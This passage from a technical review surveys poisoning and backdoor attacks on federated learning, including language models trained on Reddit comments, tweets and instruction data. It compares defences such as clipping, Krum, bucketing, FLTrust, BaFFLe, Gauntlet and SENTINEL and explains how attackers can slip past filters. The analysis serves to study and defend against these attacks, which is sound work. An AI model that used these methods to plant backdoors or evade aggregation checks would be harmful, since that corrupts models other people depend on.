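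The kind of data may explain part of this disagreement. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated Sun and colleagues' handwriting experiment and got a similar result: the backdoor succeeded about 88% of the time with no defence, and 16% with a clipping limit of 5 and added noise. The defences were less effective on text. Three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time with clipping alone. In a model that judged the sentiment of tweets, the success rate was 43% with clipping and 35% with both clipping and noise.

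The backdoors on rare inputs that Wang and colleagues designed are a harder case, because they survived both clipping and noise when 0.5% to 1% of clients were dishonest. Their geometric argument predicts this, since such a backdoor may need only a small change to the model, and clipping limits only the size of the change. However, even 0.5% is 50 times the share of clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning, and five times their figure for data poisoning. Wang and colleagues show that clipping does not stop all backdoors, but not that an attacker could plant one in a system with a billion phones.

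### Federations of organisations

For hospitals and banks, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning. They assumed that some patients or customers supplied false records, either spread across all the institutions or concentrated in a few. This had a negligible effect even under plain averaging, which they credit to the number of honest participants. The many honest institutions outweighed the few that held all the false records, and when every institution held some, its many honest patients or customers outweighed the few dishonest ones.

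They did not test model poisoning by an organisation because they consider it impractical. The members of such a federation have signed contracts and have professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would need long-term access to a member's systems. This argument concerns only the likelihood of an attack, not the damage it would do. If one hospital in five were compromised, clipping would help less than it does among phones. In the toy case, one clipped attacker still cut the average from 1.0 to 0.4. The claim that poisoning is a small danger is therefore much better supported for phones than for hospitals.

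### A wider test of backdoors

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, also study backdoors, using more kinds of data. They built a testing framework called TFLlib and simulated 100 clients, with the server picking ten at random each round. The attacker controlled 1% to 10% of the clients. They tested six backdoor attacks on images and four of them on text and tables. In every test, the server used plain averaging and no defence.

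They compared an ideal setting with a practical one. In the ideal setting, the clients have similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the practical setting, their data differ, slower devices do less training, and some updates never reach the server.

Chen and colleagues also changed how success is measured. Papers often report the attack success rate in the final round, which can be misleading if the rate varies widely between rounds. If a backdoor's success rate alternated between 100% and 0%, an experiment that ended on a 100% round would show complete success. Chen and colleagues instead average the success rate over the last tenth of training and report its standard deviation over the same rounds. The attack in this example would score 50% with a standard deviation of 50 points. They calculate the same two numbers for accuracy on the main task, to check whether the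 attack does visible damage.

In the ideal setting, several attacks came close to complete success on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the attack and the data:

- On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the rare-input attack remained effective. Model replacement, the distributed backdoor and the more durable backdoor from *Neurotoxin* did much worse.
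- On shopping records, the distributed backdoor reached a high success rate at one particular share of dishonest clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point. An operator would probably notice that.
- On CIFAR10, IMDB film reviews and AGNews news articles, several attacks still had high success rates. On CIFAR10 the rates could vary a lot between rounds, but on the two text datasets the stronger attacks did little harm to the main task.

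The text results are the most worrying because the attack worked and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, which is what a backdoor attacker wants. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors remain a real threat, though one that varies more than earlier papers suggested. Their conclusion is more cautious than that of Shejwalkar and colleagues.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. TFLlib's smallest attacker controls 1% of clients, a hundred times the 2022 limit for model poisoning, so its strong backdoors do not show what an attacker with far fewer clients could achieve. TFLlib also leaves clipping switched off. Clipping updates might stop some of these attacks, though Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the rare-input attack would be hard to stop.

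Some of TFLlib's restrictions may also make attacks look weaker than they are. Chen and colleagues say that practical attackers should not scale up their updates, because scaling damages the main task. But scaling is the central step of model replacement, and without it the attack is close to ordinary data poisoning. They mention scaling coefficients in their appendix but don't give the values, so it is unclear how far they applied this rule. The poor results for model replacement are therefore weak evidence about how well the original attack works.

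The paper attributes part of the gap between the two settings to random selection of attackers. But the settings, as it defines them, differ in the clients' data, devices and connections, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of selection. The paper also describes its results for untargeted attacks as incomplete and omits them, so it cannot confirm or correct the 2022 figures.

### What existing platforms offer

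Chen and colleagues also listed the protections in 14 software platforms for running or simulating federated learning. In their list, only three platforms have rules designed to resist poisoned updates. All three have Krum, which selects an update close to the others, and two also have Bulyan, which builds on Krum.

| Platform | Developer | Robust rule listed | Differential privacy listed |
|---|---|---|---|
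| TensorFlow Federated | Google | None | Yes |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | None | Yes |
| FATE | WeBank | None | No |
| IBM FL | IBM | Krum | Yes |
| MindSpore Federated | Huawei | None | Yes |
| PySyft | OpenMined | None | Yes |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | None | No |
| FedScope | Alibaba | Bulyan, Krum and others | Yes |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | None | Yes |
| FedScale | University of Michigan | None | Yes |
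| FedML | University of Southern California | None | Yes |
| FedLab | UESTC, China | None | Yes |
| PFLlib | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | None | Yes |
| Flower | Cambridge | Bulyan, Krum | Yes |

Chen and colleagues blame the low uptake of these rules on their complexity and their need for extra computation and infrastructure. The work of Shejwalkar and colleagues suggests another reason, which is that most operators do not need them.

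The column of missing rules may overstate how exposed the platforms are. Twelve of the 14 support differential privacy, which in federated learning normally starts by clipping every update. An operator who turns it on for privacy therefore also gets some protection against poisoning.

Google did this with Gboard. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that Google first used a model with a formal privacy guarantee in February 2022, to predict the next word in Spanish. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that Google had by then launched more than twenty such models, trained with noise and a clipping limit that adjusts itself. Google also now required differential privacy for all future models. It chose these settings to balance privacy against the quality of the keyboard's suggestions, so they may not be the best ones for stopping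 an attacker.

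## The view that the server can filter out bad updates by statistics

Clipping shrinks an attacker's update but leaves it in the average. Many researchers prefer to replace the average with a rule that gives little or no weight to an update far from the others, an approach called robust aggregation.

The approach assumes that honest clients' updates lie close together, because they train the same model for the same purpose, and that dishonest clients are a minority. If both assumptions hold, the server can look for a centre of the updates that a minority of clients cannot move far, whatever numbers they send.

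### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The simplest such rule is the coordinate-wise median. The server sorts the values it received for each parameter and takes the middle one. In the toy case the sorted list is −20, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, so the median is 1.0, the same as the average without an attack. If two of the five clients were dishonest and the other three sent 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the attackers could push the median only as far as 0.9 or 1.1. With a third attacker among the five, they would control the middle position and could set the median to any value.

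The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest numbers for each parameter and averages the rest. Dropping one number from each end of the toy list leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, whose average is 2.9 / 3 = 0.967. This is slightly too low because the server dropped an honest client's 1.1 along with the −20. The server also has to decide in advance what share to drop from each end, and that share must be at least as large as the attackers' share of the clients.

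Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in the paper that proved averaging unsafe, scores each update as a whole. They first considered a simpler rule, which picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two attackers can defeat this rule if one sacrifices its own update, sending an extreme value that moves the average onto the other's. Suppose five honest clients send 1.0, one attacker sends −65 and the other sends −10. The average of all seven numbers is −10, and the average always has the smallest total squared distance to a set of numbers, so the rule picks −10.

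Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates when it scores each one:

1. The server assumes that at most f of the n clients are dishonest.
2. For each update, it finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it.
3. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the update's score.
4. It uses the update with the lowest score as the result of the round and discards the rest.

With five clients and f = 1, Krum scores each update against its two nearest neighbours. In the toy case, 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, the two updates of 1.0 each score 0.01, and −20 scores about 878, so Krum picks 1.0. In the seven-client example, each honest update scores zero and −10 scores 363, so Krum picks an honest update and the trick fails.

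Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so every update has at least one honest neighbour among those that count towards its score. Krum can therefore select a dishonest update only if it lies fairly close to honest ones. The server must compare every pair of updates, which for 1,000 clients means about 500,000 comparisons of full-length lists. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a version that selects several updates this way and averages them, which wastes less of the honest clients' work.

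### What the proofs promise

Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent random draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient g. This would be the case if all clients drew their examples from a common pool. Let S be the typical distance between an honest update and g. They prove that Krum's expected result lies within η · S of g, where

**η = √( 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] )**

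With five clients and one attacker, η is about 4.2. The honest updates in the toy case have a spread of about 0.07, so if that is the true S, the expected result is within 0.3 of the right answer. With 100 clients and ten attackers, η is about 21, so the guarantee is much weaker.

The proof also needs η · S to be smaller than the length of g. Otherwise, a result within that distance of g could point the wrong way. The gradient shrinks as the model approaches a good solution, while the random differences between honest updates usually persist, so this condition eventually fails. When Blanchard and colleagues write that training converges, they mean that the model reaches what they describe as an almost flat region, where the gradient is no longer than η · S. Within that region, attackers can exploit the noise to steer the model. The theorem does not guarantee that the model is the best available,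 or even good. It also does not rule out backdoors, which barely affect the error on ordinary data.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how much accuracy an operator has to give up for this protection. They assume m clients with s examples each, all drawn independently from the same distribution, and a dishonest share α of less than half. If the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, the trimmed mean finds parameters whose distance from the best ones is at most about

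**α / √s + 1 / √(s · m)**

leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters. The second term is the ordinary error of learning from a limited number of examples, and it would exist without any attacker. The first is the attackers' contribution. With 100 clients, 10,000 examples each and a tenth of the clients dishonest, both terms equal 0.001, so the attack roughly doubles the error. Recruiting more clients reduces only the second term if the attackers' share stays the same.

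The median's bound has an additional term, 1 / s, which matters when each client has little data. In the example it adds only 0.0001, but with 100 examples per client all three terms would equal 0.01. But the median doesn't require the server to know how many attackers there are, and its proof holds with more extreme values in the honest gradients. Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than the two-term formula, again ignoring constants. For neural networks, whose loss is not bowl-shaped, they prove only that the gradient becomes small at some point during training.

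In their experiment, 40 clients trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Two of the clients replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that zeros became nines, and otherwise trained normally. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. But MNIST is an easy test for a defence. Khan and colleagues call it intrinsically robust, and found that about 30% of 50 leading defence papers used no other dataset.

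Since each early proof had its own assumptions, it was hard to compare the rules. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a single test for all of them. Let x̄ be the average of the honest updates, x̂ the server's result, δ the dishonest share, and ρ² a limit on the expected squared distance between any two honest updates. A rule counts as robust if, for some constant c and every δ up to a maximum below one half,

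**E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²**

where E stands for the expected value. The permitted error grows with the number of attackers and with the disagreement among honest clients. If either is zero, the rule has to return the honest average exactly. The median and Krum fail this test on their own because they can miss the average even when every client is honest.

Under this definition, a robust rule combined with the averaging over time described below brings the squared length of the gradient down to about δ · ζ², where ζ² measures how much honest clients' gradients differ because their data differ. Further training does not remove this remaining error, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no method can do so in general. But if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, honest clients' gradients differ less and less as training proceeds, and the error can disappear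 if the dishonest share is small enough.

### The cost when nobody attacks

Filtering can lower a model's accuracy even when no one is attacking. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR10, where clients' data differed and there was no attacker, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy and averaging reached 86.6%. This is partly because Krum used the update from only one of the 25 clients the server picked each round.

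The median is computed from every client's numbers, but it can discard what most of them have learned. Suppose three honest clients send (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) because each has data relevant to a different parameter. The average is (1, 1, 1), but the median for each parameter is 0, so the model learns nothing from any of them.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that this can happen even when all clients draw their data from the same source. If each honest update is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the true average is close to zero, but the median of an odd number of updates is always −1 or +1, and so is Krum's choice, no matter how many clients there are. Similarly, when a few classes dominate the data, most gradients come from those classes, and the server treats gradients from rare classes as outliers.

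When clients draw their data from the same source, they can mostly solve this by computing each gradient from more examples, which makes their updates more alike. That does not work when the clients' data differ. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with 20 honest clients on data in which each digit was rarer than the one before. Making the clients' data differ lowered accuracy from 97.72% to 80.36% with the median and from 97.95% to 89.90% with Krum, while accuracy with averaging stayed near 98.8%. The models trained with the median or Krum had learned only the two or three most common digits.

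A hospital that treats an unusual group of patients may send an update far from the others, and a filter may discard it for that reason. This side effect is awkward for a system meant to learn from many different people.

### Averaging each client's updates over time

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all treat each round separately. An attacker can exploit this by sending an update slightly off-centre, well within the spread of honest updates, and repeating the same shift every round. These shifts add up over time, whereas random errors in honest updates cancel out.

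*Learning from History* (Karimireddy et al.) proves that this weakness affects every rule that ignores which client sent which update in earlier rounds. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the error stays at or above a level proportional to δσ² / μ, however long training lasts. Here σ² is the variance of honest updates and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

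Their repair is for each client to send a running average, mₜ, instead of its latest gradient, gₜ:

**mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ**

The number β, between zero and one, sets how much weight the running average gives to past rounds. With β = 0.9, the running average covers roughly the last ten rounds. The server then applies the median, Krum or another robust rule to the running averages.

Suppose honest updates vary around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a dishonest client sends 0.9 every time. In any single round, 0.9 is within the normal range. If the honest errors are independent from round to round, averaging with β = 0.9 reduces their standard deviation to about 0.023. The dishonest client's average stays at 0.9, which is now more than four standard deviations below the centre, so a filter has a much better chance of limiting its effect.

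The method works only if the same clients keep taking part and the dishonest ones stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different set of clients can be dishonest in each round, their negative result applies to every method, including their own. Averaging over time suits hospitals that take part in every round, but a phone that may participate only once has no history to average. Averaging also reduces only the random noise in each client's updates, so if two hospitals treat different kinds of patients, their running averages will still differ.

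### Mixing updates before filtering

A second repair, bucketing, deals with those lasting differences. The server divides the updates at random into small groups, averages each group, and applies the median or Krum to the group averages. In the example where half the clients send −1 and half send +1, about half of all random pairs contain one of each and average to zero. A quarter average to −1 and a quarter to +1, so the median of the pair averages is normally zero, which is the true average of the updates.

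Averaging updates within groups of s clients reduces the expected squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of s. But one dishonest client contaminates its whole group, so the dishonest share of the inputs can also grow by a factor of s. If 20% of clients are dishonest, they can contaminate up to 40% of pairs or up to 60% of groups of three, and 60% would give the attackers a majority of the inputs.

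The bucketing paper tested pairs in two settings where clients' data differed. One was the experiment above with 20 honest clients. In the other, five of 25 clients were dishonest and all sent copies of one honest client's update, which gave that client's data far too much influence. The tests also included the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and centred clipping, which starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each update can be from that guess. With a guess of 1.0 and a limit of 0.5, the toy attacker's −20 becomes 0.5, and the average of the five updates is 0.9.

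| Rule | No attack | No attack, pairs | Copying attack | Copying attack, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

Pairing helped the median and the geometric median a great deal. Krum still did poorly under the copying attack, but the theorem does not cover Krum at a dishonest share of a fifth. The proof for Krum allows fewer than a quarter of the groups to be contaminated, so with pairs it covers a dishonest share of only up to about an eighth. Plain averaging did better than any of the filters against the copying attack, because copying an honest update moves an average only a little.

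Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping for practical use. Its main drawback is that the server has to estimate how far apart honest updates are before it can set the right limit. One simple formula for the limit worked well throughout their experiments, but they describe a limit that adapts automatically as an open problem.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses nearest neighbours instead of random groups. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the toy case, n − f = 4. The four updates closest to each honest update are the four honest ones, so every honest update becomes 1.0. The attacker's −20 becomes the average of −20, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which is about −4.3. The trimmed mean is then 1.0 instead of 0.967. The paper proves that robust training with this step achieves the best possible resistance to dishonest clients.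 The step also keeps the number of dishonest inputs the same, whereas random grouping can multiply their share. However, the server has to measure the distances between all the updates and choose a value for f.

### Detectors that look for clusters

Other defences try to identify the dishonest clients and remove them. Many compare the directions of updates using cosine distance, which is 0 for two updates that point the same way, 1 for two at right angles and 2 for opposites. It ignores length, so a client does not look suspicious just because it has more data and therefore a longer update. An algorithm then sorts the updates into clusters, and the server has to decide which cluster came from honest clients.

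In *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), the server first finds the five layers of the network on which clients' updates differ most in direction. It clusters the clients by those layers alone, on the theory that a backdoor changes only a few layers and the rest would dilute the signal. It then provisionally trusts a cluster that contains more than half of the clients.

It then checks both groups again, scoring how well each client's model lines up with the overall direction of training, averaged over rounds. This can remove a client from the trusted group or clear a suspect. The paper describes high scores as a sign of honesty, but its formulas contradict this by removing clients with high scores and clearing those with low ones. Finally, the server replaces the five layers of each remaining suspect's model with those of the most similar trusted client, and gives the result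 30% of the normal weight.

The test used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them dishonest. The honest clients had differing data, and all clients took part in every round. The table gives averages over three backdoor attacks, with the range for wrongly flagged clients. FLAME is the filter with clipping and noise mentioned earlier. AlignIns compares the directions and signs of updates. Snowball combines clustering with an anomaly detector, and was tested here without its usual warm-up stage.

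| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success rate | Honest clients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.05% | 81.91% | None |
| FLAME | 83.30% | 1.79% | 32% |
| AlignIns | 87.59% | 60.67% | 40–42% |
| Snowball | 54.86% | 5.08% | 88% |
| FedSurrogate | 87.65% | 1.77% | 5–9% |

FLAME stopped the backdoors about as well as FedSurrogate did, but it flagged about five of the 16 honest clients in a typical round, while FedSurrogate flagged about one. The extra false flags probably explain much of the four-point difference in accuracy. Even with FedSurrogate, accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with averaging.

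The defence failed as the attackers' share of the clients approached half. Their success rate stayed below 2% when they made up 35% of clients or fewer, then rose to 15% at a share of 40% and 75% at 45%. Ordinary accuracy remained at 84% to 85%, so an operator watching only that figure would have missed the failure. The size of the trusted cluster may explain the sudden change. With 20 clients, the method requires a cluster of at least 11. When nine (45%) are dishonest, only 11 honest clients remain, and if one of them is unusual, the server may have no honest cluster of the required size.

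*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) also relies on an honest majority but compares different features. The server compresses each update, losing some detail, and measures five effects, including how much the update's direction changed and how small the file became. It then takes a weighted median of the updates, giving less weight to clients whose results differ from the majority's. With nine of 25 clients dishonest, this method had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the others. All the tests used clients with similar data and attacks meant to make the whole model worse, so they don't show how the method would handle unusual honest clients or backdoors.

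A server need not rely on the majority if it has another way to recognise honest behaviour. In *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025), the server records how similar updates are during an initial period and later excludes clients that depart from that pattern. The method assumes that no attacker is present in the initial period. If an attacker joined on the first day, their updates could become part of the baseline.

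*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that at least two clients are known to be honest. The server reduces each update to two numbers that capture the directions in which the updates vary most, and uses the distance between two known honest clients to decide how close together the members of a cluster should be. It trusts the cluster that contains those two clients or lies nearest to them. This method is meant to work even when most updates in a round are malicious.

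Shome and Eiers expect honest updates to form a compact group, whereas Zhang and colleagues designed EnCAgg on the expectation that honest updates will be scattered, because clients' data differ, and that coordinated malicious ones will be close together. Either can be true, depending on the clients and the attacker, which is why a few clients known to be honest are so useful. A consortium of hospitals might be able to name two members it trusts completely. The operator of a phone keyboard would probably have to run some phones of its own, and their data might differ greatly from its users' data.

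## The view that the server should test behaviour or verify the work

Filters judge an update by comparing it with other updates, so they work only if the server knows roughly what honest updates look like. Some researchers think that if the server can't tell an update's purpose from its numbers, it should instead apply the update and test how the model behaves, or require evidence that the client did its assigned training.

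Verifying the work is attractive because it would limit a dishonest client to data poisoning, which was the much weaker attack in the 2018 experiments.

### Comparing updates with one the server trusts

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small dataset of its own, which they call the root dataset. About 100 examples can be enough, so people can collect and label them by hand. According to the paper, Google had employees type on Gboard to create such data. Each round then works as follows:

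1. The server trains the shared model on the root dataset, just as a client would, and gets its own update, g₀.
2. It measures the cosine similarity cᵢ between g₀ and each client's update gᵢ. This is one minus the cosine distance, so it runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposites.
3. It gives each client a trust score, **TSᵢ = max(0, cᵢ)**, so an update that points away from the server's own counts for nothing.
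4. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

As a formula, the result is

**g = Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ**

In the toy case, suppose the server's own update is 1.0. The attacker's −20 points the opposite way, so it scores zero. The honest updates all score 1 and become 1.0 after rescaling, so the average is 1.0. The average would still be 1.0 if three of the five clients sent −20, whereas the median would be −20.

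The experiments support this. On one version of the MNIST digits, the model trained with FLTrust had an error rate of 4% under every attack tried. The rate stayed at 4% when 60% of the clients were malicious, worked together and tuned their updates against FLTrust. An attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%. MNIST is an easy dataset, but Cao and colleagues report similar robustness on five others. Their tuned attack was meant to make the model less accurate overall, though, so the result is little evidence of how FLTrust would handle a backdoor designed to evade it.

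They also prove that the final model stays within a fixed distance of the best one, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, a single training step per round, and root data from the same distribution as the clients' data. The distance grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples. For 100 root examples and the 2016 word model, which has roughly five million parameters, that square root is about 220, so the guarantee is probably too loose to be useful for a neural network.

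FLTrust checks only the angle between the client's update and the server's, not how the model behaves. Suppose the server's update is (1, 0) and a client sends (30, 40). The cosine similarity is 0.6, so the server shrinks the client's update to (0.6, 0.8) and includes it with a weight of 0.6. The server's own update, computed from the root data, leaves the second parameter unchanged. A hospital with unusual patients might need to change that parameter, but so might an attacker planting a backdoor, and both would get the same trust score.

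### Asking clients to test the model

A hundred examples cover very little of what a model will meet in use. The clients collectively hold far more data, and Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, use it for testing as well as for training:

1. The server averages the updates as usual, which gives a candidate model.
2. It sends the candidate to a random group of clients, along with the most recent models it has accepted.
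3. Each of these clients runs the models on its own data. For every class, it records how often a model misses members of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it.
4. The client compares the latest change in these error rates with the changes between earlier models. If the latest change is an outlier, it votes to reject.
5. If at least q clients vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and goes back to the previous model.

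Malicious clients can vote too, and honest clients with little data can misjudge the model. Suppose ten clients vote, two of them are malicious, and six of the eight honest ones judge correctly. Up to four votes could then be wrong, and six clients would reject a poisoned model. The server should therefore set q at five or six.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor for cars in front of a striped wall. None of the voting clients had such pictures, so they could detect the backdoor only through its side effects on other images. Ten voters, with a quorum of five and a comparison going back 20 models, caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2–3% of clean models. A server testing alone, with a small share of the data, also caught every attack but rejected 11–19% of clean models.

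The method is sensitive to how far back the clients look. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, it caught everything with a window of 20 models and nothing with a window of ten. An operator has to choose this number without knowing what the attack will look like. The FEMNIST attack was also easy to detect, because it made the model misread an entire class of characters, which anyone with examples of that class could notice.

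An attacker can test poisoned updates on its own data and send only one that passes. Against this attacker, the server alone missed a third of the attacks in two of three data splits, while the server and clients together missed none. Andreina and colleagues attribute this to the attacker not knowing other clients' data. That seems plausible, but the experiments were small, with a handful of attacks each.

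BaFFLe needs only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation, but it uses a lot of bandwidth. With a window of 20, a newly chosen phone would have to download 22 complete models to cast one vote.

### Gauntlet and Covenant-72B

Gauntlet measures the effect of each update separately. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, designed it for training runs that anyone on the internet can join, without approval, in return for payment. A computer called a validator scores the participants and decides whose updates count. Its main measure is how much an update reduces the model's error:

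**LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)**

Here θ stands for the shared parameters, Δ for the participant's update, β for a small step size and L for the error on a random sample D of the training data. βΔ is subtracted because Gauntlet defines updates with the opposite sign from the one used so far. An update that lowers the error from 3.00 to 2.98 scores 0.02. Raw scores fluctuate from round to round, so the validator ranks the participants it has tested and keeps a running rating of each, much as online games do for players.

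A participant could earn a good rating by copying someone else's update. To discourage this, the validator assigns each participant its own portion of the data and scores the update twice, once on that portion and once on data chosen at random. It then adjusts a second number, μ:

**μ ← γ · μ + (1 − γ) · sign(score on assigned data − score on random data)**

where γ, between zero and one, sets how slowly μ changes. An update should help most on the data that produced it, so μ rises above zero for someone who did the assigned work and hovers around zero for someone who did not. The final score is the rating multiplied by μ.

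The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group. Updates must arrive on time and in the right format. Participants also send a few of their model's parameters, which show whether their copy has fallen more than about three steps behind. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so four in a row cut it to about a third.

The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reported a much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At least 70 participants contributed, each expected to have eight or more high-end Nvidia processors. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text.

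In this run, the validator also scaled updates relative to their median length. The median length in the toy case is 1.0, so the update of −20 shrinks to −1.0 and the average is 0.6, much as with clipping.

Covenant-72B shows that open participation can produce a decent model, but it is weaker evidence about security. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used 16.9 of them. The difference doesn't measure the number of attackers, because the system accepted at most 20 updates per round and also dropped those that were late, malformed or not very good.

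Besides an ordinary participant, the controlled simulations in the 2025 paper included one that processed twice the normal amount of data, whose rating rose, and one that was three rounds out of step, whose rating fell. Neither was trying to plant a backdoor. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious participant might escape detection, and that someone could do damage with a single bad update before their rating reflected it. In the first run, the validators compared only five participants per round while averaging the updates of 15, so a trusted participant would typically go at least three rounds between tests.

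Gauntlet also requires the validator to have the assigned data, because it scores updates on that data. In these runs, the data was public web text. Most federated systems don't give the server this access. A server cannot score updates on a hospital's patient records, for example, because it does not have them.

### Recomputing the work

The most direct way to verify a client's training is to repeat part of it. The client records its intermediate results, and the verifier picks a few steps, reruns them from the recorded starting points on the same data, and checks that the results match the client's. Proof-of-Learning, which Lidin and colleagues discuss as a forerunner of Gauntlet, works roughly this way.

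Sampling is more likely to catch fraud when more of the record is false. A verifier that reruns a random 1% of a client's 300 steps is certain to catch a client that invented all of them, but has only a 1% chance of catching a client that falsified one. Rerunning every step would catch both, but checking would then use half of the available computing power. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) rejects both sampling and full rerunning for training large models over the internet, partly because some attacks ruin a model within a few steps, before a random check is likely to find them.

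Strict recomputation also penalises a participant who improves on the recipe, for example by using more data than required. This is one reason Gauntlet scores results instead.

The bigger obstacle in federated learning is again the data, because a verifier that reruns a hospital's training needs the hospital's records. Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs might avoid this, though both have drawbacks. Even a perfect proof would show only that the client ran the right program on some data. In the 2026 instruction-tuning experiments by Zhao, Hu and Liu, the clients followed the rules exactly, and the model still acquired a backdoor from their poisoned examples.

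Checking where a contribution came from can nonetheless catch things that checking its quality misses. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied a form of reinforcement learning in which participants exchange worked answers to problems as text, and each trains its own model on the answers that earn a high reward. A simple program gives the reward for correct formatting and a correct final answer. One participant in four was malicious and inserted an irrelevant phrase into otherwise correct solutions. Within about 40 rounds, the honest participants' models were inserting the phrase into almost all of their answers. A similar attack taught them that 2 + 2 = 5, with a success rate of around 90%.

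Both attacks passed the reward check because it covered only the format and the final answer. Two defences stopped them. In one, honest participants calculated how likely the shared model was to have written each answer, which amounts to checking that the sender did the assigned work. This mainly suits cases where everyone has the same model. In the other, a separate language model judged the text. The only attack to survive used correct but needlessly long answers, which make the trained model expensive to run. A judge can help here because the contributions are readable, unlike ordinary updates.

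### Checking what passes between layers

When a model is too large for one participant's hardware, the trainers can split it by layers. One participant runs the first few layers on a batch of text and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to whoever holds the next few. After the last layer, gradients pass back through the participants in reverse order. A dishonest participant in the middle can corrupt the activations or the gradients. Each participant holds only part of the model, so the server can't compare complete updates.

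SENTINEL places trusted computers, called verifiers, between the stages. At each stage, several participants hold copies of the same layers and process different batches. The verifier keeps a running average over time of the activations they send, and another of the gradients. These are like the running average that Karimireddy and colleagues ask each client to keep, but they cover all participants at the stage. The verifier then uses four distance measures, including the share of numbers whose sign differs, to check how far each participant's output is from the average. A participant whose distance is unusually large compared with recent honest distances gets a violation. Five violations lead to a ban, an extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban, and 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. If an early stage sends corrupted data, the verifier there alerts the verifiers downstream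 so that they don't penalise honest participants for passing it on.

This method takes much less computation than recomputing the work, and is much closer to the statistical filters. It requires that fewer than half of the participants at each stage are malicious, that the participants at the first and last layers are honest, and that there is a warm-up period without attackers, which lasted 1,000 steps in the experiments.

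Most of the tests used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters spread over 128 participants. The F1 score combines the share of flagged participants who were malicious with the share of malicious participants who were flagged. A perfect score is 100%.

| Test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Corrupted activations, 25% malicious | 88–100% |
| Corrupted gradients, eight attacks, 25% malicious | 86–100% |
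| Corrupted gradients, four other attacks, 25% malicious | 0% |
| Mixture of attacks, 37.5% malicious | 87–90% |
| Mixture of activation attacks, 4-billion-parameter model | 80% |

In the 4-billion-parameter test, SENTINEL missed nearly a third of the malicious participants, but the final model was still almost as good as one trained without attackers.

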